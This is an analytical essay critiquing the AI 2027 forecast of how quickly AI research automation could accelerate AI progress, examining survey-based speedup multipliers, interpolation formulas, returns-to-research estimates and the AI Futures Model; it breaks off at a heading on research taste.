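The estimate of 24 starts from the five interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked the researchers to assume that compute for research would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies. They then asked how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years.

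| Researcher | Speedup over the next few years of progress | Speedup over ten years of progress | Their separate factors multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | Not given | Partly in words |
| 3 | 20 (for 60 years of progress) | Not given | 400 to 20,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | Partly in words |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | About 1.5 |

The geometric mean of the direct answers is about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double it because the question was about AI progress as a whole, and they attribute about half of that progress to software. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for having only the best researchers. Doubling slightly overstates the software speedup. If compute keeps growing at its normal rate and supplies half of normal progress, a fivefold overall speedup requires software progress to be nine times as fast, not ten. Converting each answer this way gives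 a final multiplier of about 21.

The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as having no bugs or better-designed experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that these answers multiply to about 14 on average, well above the direct answers. The individual answers make this average weaker evidence than it seems that lists of factors give estimates that are too high. Three researchers gave a number for every factor, and only Researcher 3's product is far above the direct answer. Researcher 5's is half of it. Researcher 4 said that smaller experiments would "massively" speed things up, so someone had to choose a number for that answer. Most of the factor answers also described how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, and Forethought warns that the whole project may not speed up as much.

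### Why the agreement is weak evidence

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two survey-based estimates came out so close, at 26 and 24, and chose 25. Both include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends, so their agreement is no evidence that the 2.5 is right. If the true figure were 1.25, the bottom of the stated range, the estimates would fall to 13 and 12 and agree just as well. The shared factor doesn't explain the agreement, since without it the estimates would still be close, at about 10 each.

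The estimates of 24 and 26 agree only because the 26 includes the penalty for less varied ideas and the 24 doesn't. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, which would preserve the company's mix of people, but Kokotajlo and Lifland then replace that mix with copies of the best employees, so the penalty should apply to the 24 too. That would lower it to about 12. Dropping the penalty from both would instead leave the 24 unchanged and raise the 26 to about 53.

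They were also free to choose several of the inputs. Changing the 40% to 20% or 60% would have changed the estimate from 26 to about 10 or 52. The interview answers may not have influenced Lifland's choices, but he had probably already seen them, because he had commented on a draft of Forethought's report.

Forethought also interviewed only five people, whom it found through existing contacts and considers most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. A multiplier of 10 or 50 would fit these surveys about as well as 25.

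### Multipliers beyond the human range

Kokotajlo and Lifland can't survey anyone about working with a SIAR, so they extrapolate from differences between people. They use their friends' figure for research taste alone, 3.25, because they expect engineering to matter little once AI does all of it superbly. A SIAR is two such steps beyond the best human, so they apply the figure twice. This gives a factor of about 10 (3.25 × 3.25), which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

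Squaring the survey answer also squares its error. The SIAR's multiplier would be 100 if the true ratio between best and median taste were 2, and 625 if it were 5. The eight friends also supplied the 2.5 behind the SAR's multiplier, so an error in their judgement affects both stages.

For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a further 1.25 jumps of the same size, which would multiply the speed of progress by about 18. They lower this factor to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives a total speedup of 2,000 times.

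All this assumes that better taste keeps improving research well beyond the level of the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland think an AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than people do. They argue that the value of better researchers shows no sign of levelling off at the top of the human range, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay just above the best person alive. This is a decent reason to expect some room for improvement but, as they acknowledge, it gives little idea how much. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, but they think the story would be much the same if it stopped at a thousand.

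At this level, the multiplier also becomes hard to define. If an AI discovers something that humans would never have found, the human-only time is infinite, and so is the multiplier.

### How much the wording matters

Answers to hypothetical questions can change a great deal with the wording. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI academics who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the median date for human-level AI moved from 2047 to 2116 when the wording changed. The sample was too large for this to be a fluke, and AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, notes that the two wordings have always produced very different answers.

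Those dates are now mainly of historical interest. They were already one to five decades earlier than in the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the 2024 survey, has "sooner than we thought" in its title. But the 69-year gap is still a reason for caution about the method. Forethought's interviews show something similar on a small scale. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speedup over the next three years' worth of progress but only about a threefold speedup over ten years' worth, while Researcher 5 gave a higher answer for the longer period.

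Respondents may also confuse doing more with achieving more. In a survey of how people use AI at work, METR (2026) distinguishes between the speed of someone's work and its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days but that the project hardly needed. METR expects people who think about speed to give higher answers than people who think about value. Asking "how much faster would research go?" prompts people to think about speed, but the progress multiplier is supposed to measure what the research achieves.

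In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Such growth would be a threefold acceleration, counting hardware as well as software. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

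If compute keeps growing as usual and supplies half of progress, a software multiplier of 5 implies roughly a threefold overall acceleration. So most of the panel doubted that progress would speed up by then even as much as it would with an SC. When told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, but the experts barely moved, to 20.5%. Their estimates went above 50% only when they were told to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers.

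The deadline explains some of this caution, since an AI that arrived in 2027 would have little time to produce the required progress. But if Kokotajlo and Lifland were right about a software multiplier of 25, overall progress would be about 13 times as fast, and six years' worth would take under six months. The panel evidently expected much smaller multipliers, or doubted that good results on research projects would mean AI could do the actual job.

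The pilot had 18 participants, whose estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so it can't settle which multiplier is right, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Superforecasters have also been too sceptical about AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts, who had also underestimated it. By November 2026 METR put Anthropic's pace at about twice its historical rate, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, noted that this was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

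### Amdahl's law

A common objection to large multipliers comes from computer engineering. Amdahl's law states that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time left unchanged + share that speeds up ÷ its speedup)

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 100 times faster, research as a whole goes just under twice as fast. If 10% of their time goes to a task that AI can't speed up, such as gathering data from people, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

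Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of tasks, and better researchers would change the list. For example, an AI might be very good at choosing experiments but unable to help run them, in a company where running them takes half of everyone's time. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speedup to a factor of two. But if the company can learn as much from one experiment the AI chooses as from five ordinary ones, it can run that one instead of the five. Progress is then about five times as fast, although no experiment runs any faster.

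The logic is sound, but the reply helps least for the SC, which by definition excels at running experiments but may have unremarkable taste. Faster coding alone would give a multiplier of 5 only if coding took about 80% of researchers' time, which Kokotajlo and Lifland don't assume. They rely on gains from smaller, better-monitored experiments and from moving compute between projects, and their estimates of those gains are guesses that no survey supports.

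Their own survey limits how much of the SAR's speedup can come from better choices. A SAR has the taste of the best human. If a company of people with the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one of people with median taste, and a real staff is already halfway between the two on a log scale, the gain is the square root of 3.25, or about 1.8. The remaining factor of about 14 has to come from the AIs' speed and numbers. These may also improve the choices, since thousands of fast researchers can think longer about each experiment.

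Only the SIAR and ASI estimates depend mostly on the reply, because their whole increase comes from taste beyond the human range. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much there is to gain from better taste. One thought that even near-optimal choices wouldn't be much better than those competent researchers already make, because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI that could pick them out would gain a great deal.

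### Scarce compute for experiments

Most of Forethought's interviewees said the main limit on progress was the time it takes to run experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra labour would not bring enormous speedups. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. For example, training on human feedback works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have abandoned it.

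Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* takes this objection furthest. It argues that if compute is the limit, a company should use it only on the best ideas. An AI whose research ideas are no better than the best human's would therefore add nothing, and the company should run no copies of it.

This objection goes too far. It would be true if the best human could plan and interpret every experiment in the company, but no one has the time. Having that person's judgement for every experiment would help, perhaps by the factor of 1.8 above. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that thousands of equally good researchers would be worth many times more than a few.

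Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that they already allow for scarce compute, which is why researchers who are 30 times faster speed up progress only sevenfold. But their extrapolation from the Slack poll puts no upper limit on the speedup. If every tenfold cut in compute leaves research at 40% of its speed, every tenfold increase in the researchers' speed makes progress four times faster. Researchers a thousand times faster would then make progress 64 times faster on the same chips. If some experiments need a fixed amount of compute, the gains would level off at some point. Kokotajlo and Lifland were wary of extrapolating as far as a hundredfold, but the poll can't show whether the gains start to level off before thirtyfold.

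The poll also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish. A researcher with a tenth of the chips can still run a small experiment in an hour. But that hour would feel like 30 hours to a researcher who thinks 30 times faster, and extra chips wouldn't shorten it if the experiment's steps have to run one after another.

Kokotajlo and Lifland offer other evidence that talent matters when compute is limited. AI companies pay their top researchers enormous salaries, which would be odd if only chips mattered. But those salaries show how much a company values a few more excellent researchers when they are rare, and it might value the fifty-thousandth much less. They also cite the sixfold answer from their survey, but that answer came from the same eight friends.

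In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine two AI companies with the same total compute. The normal one has 4,000 staff and a year to work. The slow one has 800 staff, none of them better than today's median, and only a week. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slow one achieved in its week, which makes the normal company at least ten times as productive. They infer that an automated company with 200,000 world-class workers and the equivalent of 50 years should be at least ten times as productive as the normal one, and their best guess is 20 times.

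The comparison is a useful challenge to the view that having less labour would cripple a company but having more would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why this view might be true. Cutting a farm's water to a hundredth would greatly reduce its wheat harvest, but multiplying it by a hundred would hardly increase the harvest. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the compute available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making labour useless. This is a fair point, but companies had time over those years to adapt their methods and hire more people. Suddenly losing most of its labour would disrupt a company's methods, which were designed for a large staff, and abundant labour would bring no gain to match that part of the loss. The figure of 20 also isn't independent support for the SAR's 25, since Lifland helped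 to write the argument behind it, and the argument's numbers of workers and their speed come from *AI 2027*.

The forecasters have since given the objection more weight. Their April 2025 model for predicting when an SC would arrive had labour as the only input to software progress. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project added compute for experiments, which by itself delayed the predicted arrival by about a year. In the new model, better coding matters less and less as experiments run short of compute.

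## Combining the estimates into calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need a median of four years to get from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Dividing this by the SC's multiplier of 5 gives 0.8 years. Their simulation gives only about 0.3 years, mainly because the multiplier rises between SC and SAR.

Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier works only if both refer to equally difficult research. The companion model that forecast the SC's arrival incorrectly assumed that an AI with a twofold speedup would double the rate of software progress indefinitely, even as the easy ideas ran out. Lifland illustrated the mistake on AXRP with an AI that speeds up research a million times but arrives when algorithms are almost as good as they can be. Progress would be slow because little would be left to discover, although the same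 AI would transform research if it were available today.

### How the multiplier rises

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain how the multiplier rises only in a footnote, which reads "The interpolation is done exponentially." The formula below is a reconstruction based on that footnote and their published results.

Suppose that each equal share of the work raises the multiplier by the same factor. The first gap contains four human-only years of work, and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over it. Each human-only year of work therefore multiplies it by about 1.5, taking it from 5 to 7.5, then 11, 17 and 25. The first human-only year of work takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18, for a total of 145 days, or 0.40 years.

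The general formula uses much smaller slices of work. Let H be the human-only time, m0 and m1 the multipliers at the start and end of the gap, and x the share of the work already done, from 0 to 1. The multiplier at that point is

m(x) = m0 × (m1/m0)^x

A small slice of work, dx, would take humans H dx years, so with AI it takes H dx ÷ m(x). Adding up all the slices from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

calendar time = (H/m0) × (1 − m0/m1) ÷ ln(m1/m0)

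where ln is the natural logarithm. H/m0 is the time the gap would take if the multiplier never rose. The rest of the formula reduces this to allow for the rise, by about half if the multiplier grows fivefold and by about 60% if it grows tenfold.

The early work takes most of the calendar time because the multiplier is lowest then. Between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), the first half of the work takes 76% of the time. Doubling the SIAR's multiplier from 250 to 500 would therefore shorten that period only from 0.30 to 0.24 years.

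### The three gaps

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Average speedup | Time from the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The formula gives 0.40 years for the first gap, but this leaves out the 15% chance that the SC is already a SAR. Including that chance lowers the median to about 0.34 years, which rounds to the published figure.

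The formula also reproduces the published 90th percentile for this gap, giving 0.96 years where Kokotajlo and Lifland give 0.95. They report two inconsistent figures for the 90th percentile of the human-only time, 10 years and 20. The simulation must have used 10, because 20 would have given the calendar time a 90th percentile of about 1.8 years.

The published results don't match another possible reading of "exponentially", in which the multiplier grows by a constant factor per month. Under that reading, the second and third gaps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years.

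Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the gap between SAR and SIAR. The 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts their upper estimate of 380 human-only years into 5.9 calendar years, and a 90th percentile of 56 years for this gap would be inconsistent with their upper end of 2034 for the SIAR's arrival.

Matching their numbers doesn't show that the multiplier would rise this way, and they give no reason for choosing an exponential rise. An exponential rise assumes that an AI halfway to a SAR provides a good part of the extra speedup. That is plausible if research taste improves gradually, but less so in the 30% of cases where the SC lacks something that only a scientific advance can supply. The multiplier might then stay near 5 until the advance arrives, so five human-only years of work would take a year instead of six months. If the multiplier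 rose only at each milestone, the three gaps would take 1.9 years in total, compared with about 0.85 under the formula.

The rise may also be quicker than Kokotajlo and Lifland's interpolation implies. They assume elsewhere that early research brings larger gains than later research, but their interpolation spreads the gains evenly. Applying that assumption within the gap between SAR and SIAR would shorten the gap by about 14%.

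The AI Futures Project later found that a similar interpolation in the companion model had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the SC. A bug caused about half of the overestimate, and the choice of curve caused the rest. That interpolation covered a different stretch of AI progress, but the error shows that the curve between two guessed multipliers can matter as well as the guesses.

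### From durations to dates

Starting from an SC in March 2027, the simulation produces the following dates.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Date in the *AI 2027* story |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 |

In the story, ASI arrives four months before the forecast's median because the writers had settled the plot before they finished adjusting the forecast. Lifland told AXRP that rewriting the story around a takeoff twice as fast or slow would have been a lot of work. He and Kokotajlo considered the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians, which is fair because the interval for ASI covers more than seventy years.

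The three median durations add up to about nine months, but March 2027 and April 2028 are thirteen months apart. Similarly, the last gap has a median length of two months, but the median dates for SIAR and ASI are five months apart.

This is expected, because the sum of the medians need not equal the median of the total when the distributions have long upper tails. If three independent stages each have a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking two years, the median for each stage is one month. But all three take one month only 22% of the time, so the median total is more than two years. The effect is weaker but still present in the *AI 2027* forecast, where a run that is slow in one gap tends to be slow in the others.

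Lifland gave AXRP a larger example from his later forecasts. His median date for top-expert-dominating AI was three years after his median date for an automated coder, but his median estimate of the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. Subtracting one published median date from another therefore tends to overestimate how long the forecaster expects the stage between them to take.

### Changing the inputs

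Calendar time is proportional to human-only time. If humans needed 10 years to get from SC to SAR instead of 4, that gap would take about 1.0 calendar years instead of 0.40. If they needed 380 years to get from SAR to SIAR, the upper end of the stated range, that gap would take about 6 calendar years instead of 0.30.

Changing one multiplier has a smaller effect if the others stay the same. Halving the SC's multiplier to 2.5 lengthens the first gap from 0.40 to 0.63 years. The gap less than doubles because the multiplier still rises to 25 by the end. The SAR's multiplier matters more because it affects two gaps. If it were 10, near the low end of the survey-based ranges, the first two gaps would take a total of 1.14 years instead of 0.69. If it were 50, they would take 0.50 years.

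The forecasters at FutureSearch expected much less help from AI than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. They estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR at 11.5 human-only years and about one calendar year, which implies an average speedup of about 11 or 12, compared with 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Comparing the ends of FutureSearch's two ranges gives 13 and 18. FutureSearch's speedups are crude figures from the pooled answers of three people, but all are below 25, the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland give the SAR at the start of the gap.

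### Short medians and long tails

The median takeoff is short because the longest stretches of human work come when the multiplier is highest. The last gap accounts for 95 of the 118 human-only years in the three central estimates, but only about a fifth of the calendar time. The first gap, from SC to SAR, has the lowest multiplier and takes up nearly half of the calendar time, so the median depends heavily on it.

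The upper tail depends on the last gap instead. The formula converts the upper ends of the three human-only ranges (10, 380 and 1,000,000 years) into about 1, 6 and 1,700 calendar years. Dividing the last gap's estimates by a multiplier of several hundred shortens them all but leaves their ratios unchanged, so the upper estimate is still more than ten thousand times the median.

The lower tail is just as extreme. If humans alone would need 2.4 years to get from SIAR to ASI, the formula gives a day and a half. The published lower end is 0.01 years, or just under four days.

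### What the simulation leaves out

Kokotajlo and Lifland list two important omissions: uncertainty about the multipliers and growth in compute.

Including uncertainty about the multipliers would widen the range in both directions. One of the survey-based estimates for the SAR has a 90% interval from 8 to 139. If the human-only time stays at 19 years and the SIAR's multiplier is always ten times the SAR's, going from the SAR to the SIAR could take from three weeks to eleven months. The median would change much less, as long as the central multipliers were about right. But any errors would probably be in the same direction at every stage, since the multipliers for SAR, SIAR and ASI all use answers from the same eight people. Halving every multiplier would double the median takeoff time from thirteen months to twenty-six.

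Leaving out compute growth makes the forecast too slow, mainly in the upper tail. At the recent growth rate of roughly threefold a year, a company's compute would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 in the four months of a typical early gap. Over a decade or more, extra chips could shorten many of the runs in which software progress stalls, though perhaps not all, since Lifland told AXRP he expects compute growth to slow considerably in the 2030s.

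The AI Futures Project's later model, which has a slower median takeoff, includes compute growth. The AI Futures Project describes the model's results as less "binary", with lower probabilities of both very fast and very slow takeoffs, and thinks compute growth is the main reason. More compute can explain why very slow takeoffs are less likely, but it can't explain why very fast ones are less likely too, which the AI Futures Project attributes mainly to a new way of estimating whether AI can keep speeding up its own improvement.

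Kokotajlo and Lifland say their list of omissions is incomplete, and training time may be another omission. Their simulation raises the multiplier continuously, as if each software improvement made the company's AI better immediately. In practice, the company usually has to train a model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Including this delay would hardly change a takeoff that lasts decades, but it could rule out one whose last step takes four days. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added training time to its newer forecasting model, which lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs.

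## Estimating returns to research from past trends

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess how quickly AI research would get harder. The main alternative is to estimate this from history, by comparing the effort put into a technology with how much it improved. Economists have done this for computer chips, crop yields, medicines and whole economies. For AI software, the result is usually expressed as the *returns to research* (r), the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For example, if the total work put into a program doubles, r is 2 if the program becomes four times as efficient and about 0.5 if it becomes only 1.4 times as efficient.

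### From r to the speed of takeoff

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its software has just become twice as good, so that it does twice as much research per month as before. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of software, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the AI now works twice as fast. The length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it, called the *doubling ratio* (b), is therefore

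b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last one. The AI does that research at twice the speed, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took a month.

| r | b | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
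| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If r stays above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 3.4 months for r = 2. Real software would reach physical limits first, so r can't stay above 1 forever.

The formula also assumes that twice as much research effort brings progress twice as fast. It may not, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, allows for this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

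growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, E is current research effort, and θ is a constant. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a smaller λ means more duplicated work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. When AI does all the research, effort is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β) and the doubling ratio b becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The threshold is still r = 1, but duplication brings b closer to 1 on both sides of it. For example, with r at 2, b is 0.84 when λ is 0.5, compared with 0.71 when λ is 1.

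### What the records show

Estimating r requires good records of both research effort and improvement, which few kinds of software have. Epoch AI's best data came from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, whose developers measure how much each change improves its playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If AI research were like chess programming, progress would probably slow down after full automation, though the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

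Chess programming may differ from AI research. Counting tests is also a strange way to measure effort for this purpose, since each test is an experiment that uses computing power. The 0.83 may reflect the returns to running experiments more than the returns to thinking.

Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), software that solves logic problems, and software for linear programming. All four median estimates are above 1, but none is significantly above it. Epoch AI had only one data point for each field, an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. Most of the uncertainty about r therefore remains after the calculation. Two of the estimates also use the wrong measure of efficiency. The vision data track the cost of training and the reinforcement learning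 data track the number of examples needed, but the equation uses the cost of running an AI that does research.

A later analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that again fall on both sides of 1. It attributes this spread to poor measures of both effort and improvement, and proposes experiments as the remedy.

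A deeper problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't solve, is that labour and chips have grown together. Suppose that in a typical year a company's research labour grows 1.6-fold, its chip stock grows fourfold and its algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, which is close to recent experience. If labour accounts for all of the efficiency gain, r is about 2.7. If it accounts for half, r is about 1.3, and if it accounts for a quarter, r is about 0.7. Past data don't show which is right, because companies have never increased one input for long without the other. Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to treat its estimates as strong evidence that software could speed up its own improvement on fixed hardware.

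Still, research on software has evidently had much higher returns than research across the US economy, for which Epoch AI estimates that r is about 0.25. Anyone who assumes that AI research will soon face the diminishing returns of an average industry needs an argument for it.

### How Davidson adjusted the estimates

Davidson's 2023 model used an r of about 1.25 for software. Two years later, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two values are almost the same, but Davidson reached the later one through several large adjustments that happen to cancel out.

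| Step | Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in computer vision | Starting point, from Epoch AI's data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy ideas at new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
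| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Only the starting point comes straight from data about research effort. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. The 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch AI found nine months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found sixteen. Davidson attributes the difference to the growing scale of hardware, though the two studies also differed in other ways. The remaining rows are guesses.

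These are sensible things to adjust for, and showing each step lets readers change the ones they disagree with. But accepting only the upward adjustments gives 4, and accepting only the downward ones gives about 0.1. Davidson's range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers most of that span and is too wide to be much use for forecasting takeoff by itself. In the simple formula, if the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take about eleven weeks at 3.6 and about 1,500 years at 0.4.

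Davidson and Houlden combined r with estimates of the initial speedup from automation and of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

### Cheaper models or better ones

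The second row of Davidson's table concerns a dispute over what should count as output. Most efficiency records measure how much less compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of ability. A company could use such a gain to run more copies of the same AI, but AI companies mostly use their gains to train better models with the same compute. A better model may make discoveries that a hundred copies of a mediocre one would miss.

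So records that hold ability fixed probably understate the returns. But improvements in ability have no natural unit. Someone has to judge how many ordinary researchers a brilliant one is worth, while the chips saved by a new algorithm can simply be counted. Davidson and Houlden convert better abilities into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which the AI Futures Project considers much less natural than measuring the quality of an AI's research taste.

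This partly explains why Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses for *AI 2027* implied an r of about 4. They measured output by how much an AI speeds up research, so an AI with better ideas counted for more.

Their figure isn't comparable to the 4 in the third row of Davidson's table, which has not yet been reduced to account for compute no longer growing. Kokotajlo and Lifland's thought experiment already holds compute fixed, so their 4 should include that penalty. That 4 is better compared with Davidson's 1.7, or with 1.2 if returns also fall over time. Most of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from the guess that humans could cross the range of research ability in five years. The values Kokotajlo and Lifland used in their model, 2.77 and 1.56, were much closer to Davidson's and correspond to doubling ratios of 0.64 and 0.78.

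### The structure of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project began modelling the growth of research taste directly instead of guessing how long humans would need. Its model has three stages but uses the same equations in all of them.

The first stage ends with the automated coder (AC). The model's forecast date for the AC is some years later than the one in *AI 2027*, mainly because the model has AI speeding up research less before then. In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researchers, and AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding helps when chips are scarce, how good the AI's taste is when the AC arrives, and how quickly it improves. After that, humans contribute nothing, and the third stage runs until AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

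The model calculates research effort as research taste multiplied by *experiment throughput*, the rate at which the company can run experiments. Throughput depends on both coding labour and compute, so when chips are scarce, most of the acceleration in the third stage has to come from taste.

Whether taste alone is enough depends on two rates. One, m, is how many times an AI's taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The other, β, is how much harder further improvement gets each time software efficiency doubles. If compute and throughput stay fixed, the doubling ratio is

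b = 2^(β/m − 1)

This is the earlier formula with m/β in place of r. The model's central values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of software efficiency makes the AI's taste about 19% better, but the next doubling takes about 24% more research effort. Taste improves slightly more slowly than the required effort grows, and m/β is 0.79. This is close to the chess estimate of r, although the two use different measures of output.

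The AI Futures Project calls it a *taste-only singularity* when taste improves fast enough that each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last. This doesn't happen with the central values, which give a b of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer. But both rates that determine b are very uncertain. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, roughly its value in the *AI 2027* forecast. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a b below the *AI 2027* value, because the modellers assumed that an AI that learns to code quickly probably acquires taste quickly too.

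A takeoff can be fast without a taste-only singularity. In the full model, the company can buy more chips, and better coding still helps a little. The calculation of b leaves out both of these factors, as well as the limits of intelligence, which slow takeoff somewhat. Under Lifland's estimates, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a year and a 43% chance within three years.

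Lifland then raises the second figure to 60% by judgement, mostly because the model ignores the possibility that AI would speed up chip design and production. According to Kwa's summary of the model, Lifland's median simulation takes five years to get from AC to ASI, but Lifland's own median is two years and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. The forecast still relies on intuition, even though a better model has replaced the guessed human-only times. Some of that intuition is now applied at the end, where readers can see how much it changes the result.

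### How much of the model rests on data

The forecasters combine three parameters to estimate b, and others affect how long the second stage lasts.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Taste of a top researcher compared with the median | 3.7 times | Small surveys |
| Gain in AI's taste per doubling of effective compute | About 19% | How fast AI has moved through the human range in other fields |
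| Extra effort needed after each doubling of software efficiency | About 24% | Past software progress, with the problems described above |
| AI's taste when the AC arrives | Uncertain | Mostly judgement |
| Speed of research with unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 times today's (90% interval) | Researchers' answers to hypothetical questions |

The second row matters most. The AI Futures Project thinks it accounts for most of the difference between the old takeoff forecast and the new one, and Kwa lists it among the parameters to which the length of takeoff is most sensitive. It is based on more data than a guess about human-only time, since there are records of how long AI took to go from amateur to champion at various tasks. But those records apply to research taste only by analogy. Research gives slower and noisier feedback than most fields in which anyone has measured AI against people,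 and the AI Futures Project had no direct measurements of taste in 2025.

Kwa has a more basic doubt about the first row. The model places a top researcher about three standard deviations above the median, with 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and assumes that every further three standard deviations multiply taste by another 3.7. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would therefore have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's taste. Kwa has no idea whether such an AI could find research ideas 50 times as good.

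This doubt applies within the range the model uses, because the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) puts it at about nine standard deviations, three for the best human and six more. Nobody has ever met a person like that in any field, so the figure is only an extension of the scale. The forecasters reply that their model slows the growth of taste as it approaches a limit, and that in a survey of twelve people the ratio per standard deviation looked about the same near the top of the human range as across its upper half. The survey supports the curve up to three standard deviations, but the only evidence for the next six is that the curve hasn't flattened by that point.

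Kwa also points out that the model gives a company the average taste of its researchers. But the few best researchers set the direction for everyone else, so their taste probably matters more than it does in an average. If so, a small improvement in their taste would matter more than the model assumes, which would favour a faster takeoff.

### TasteVal

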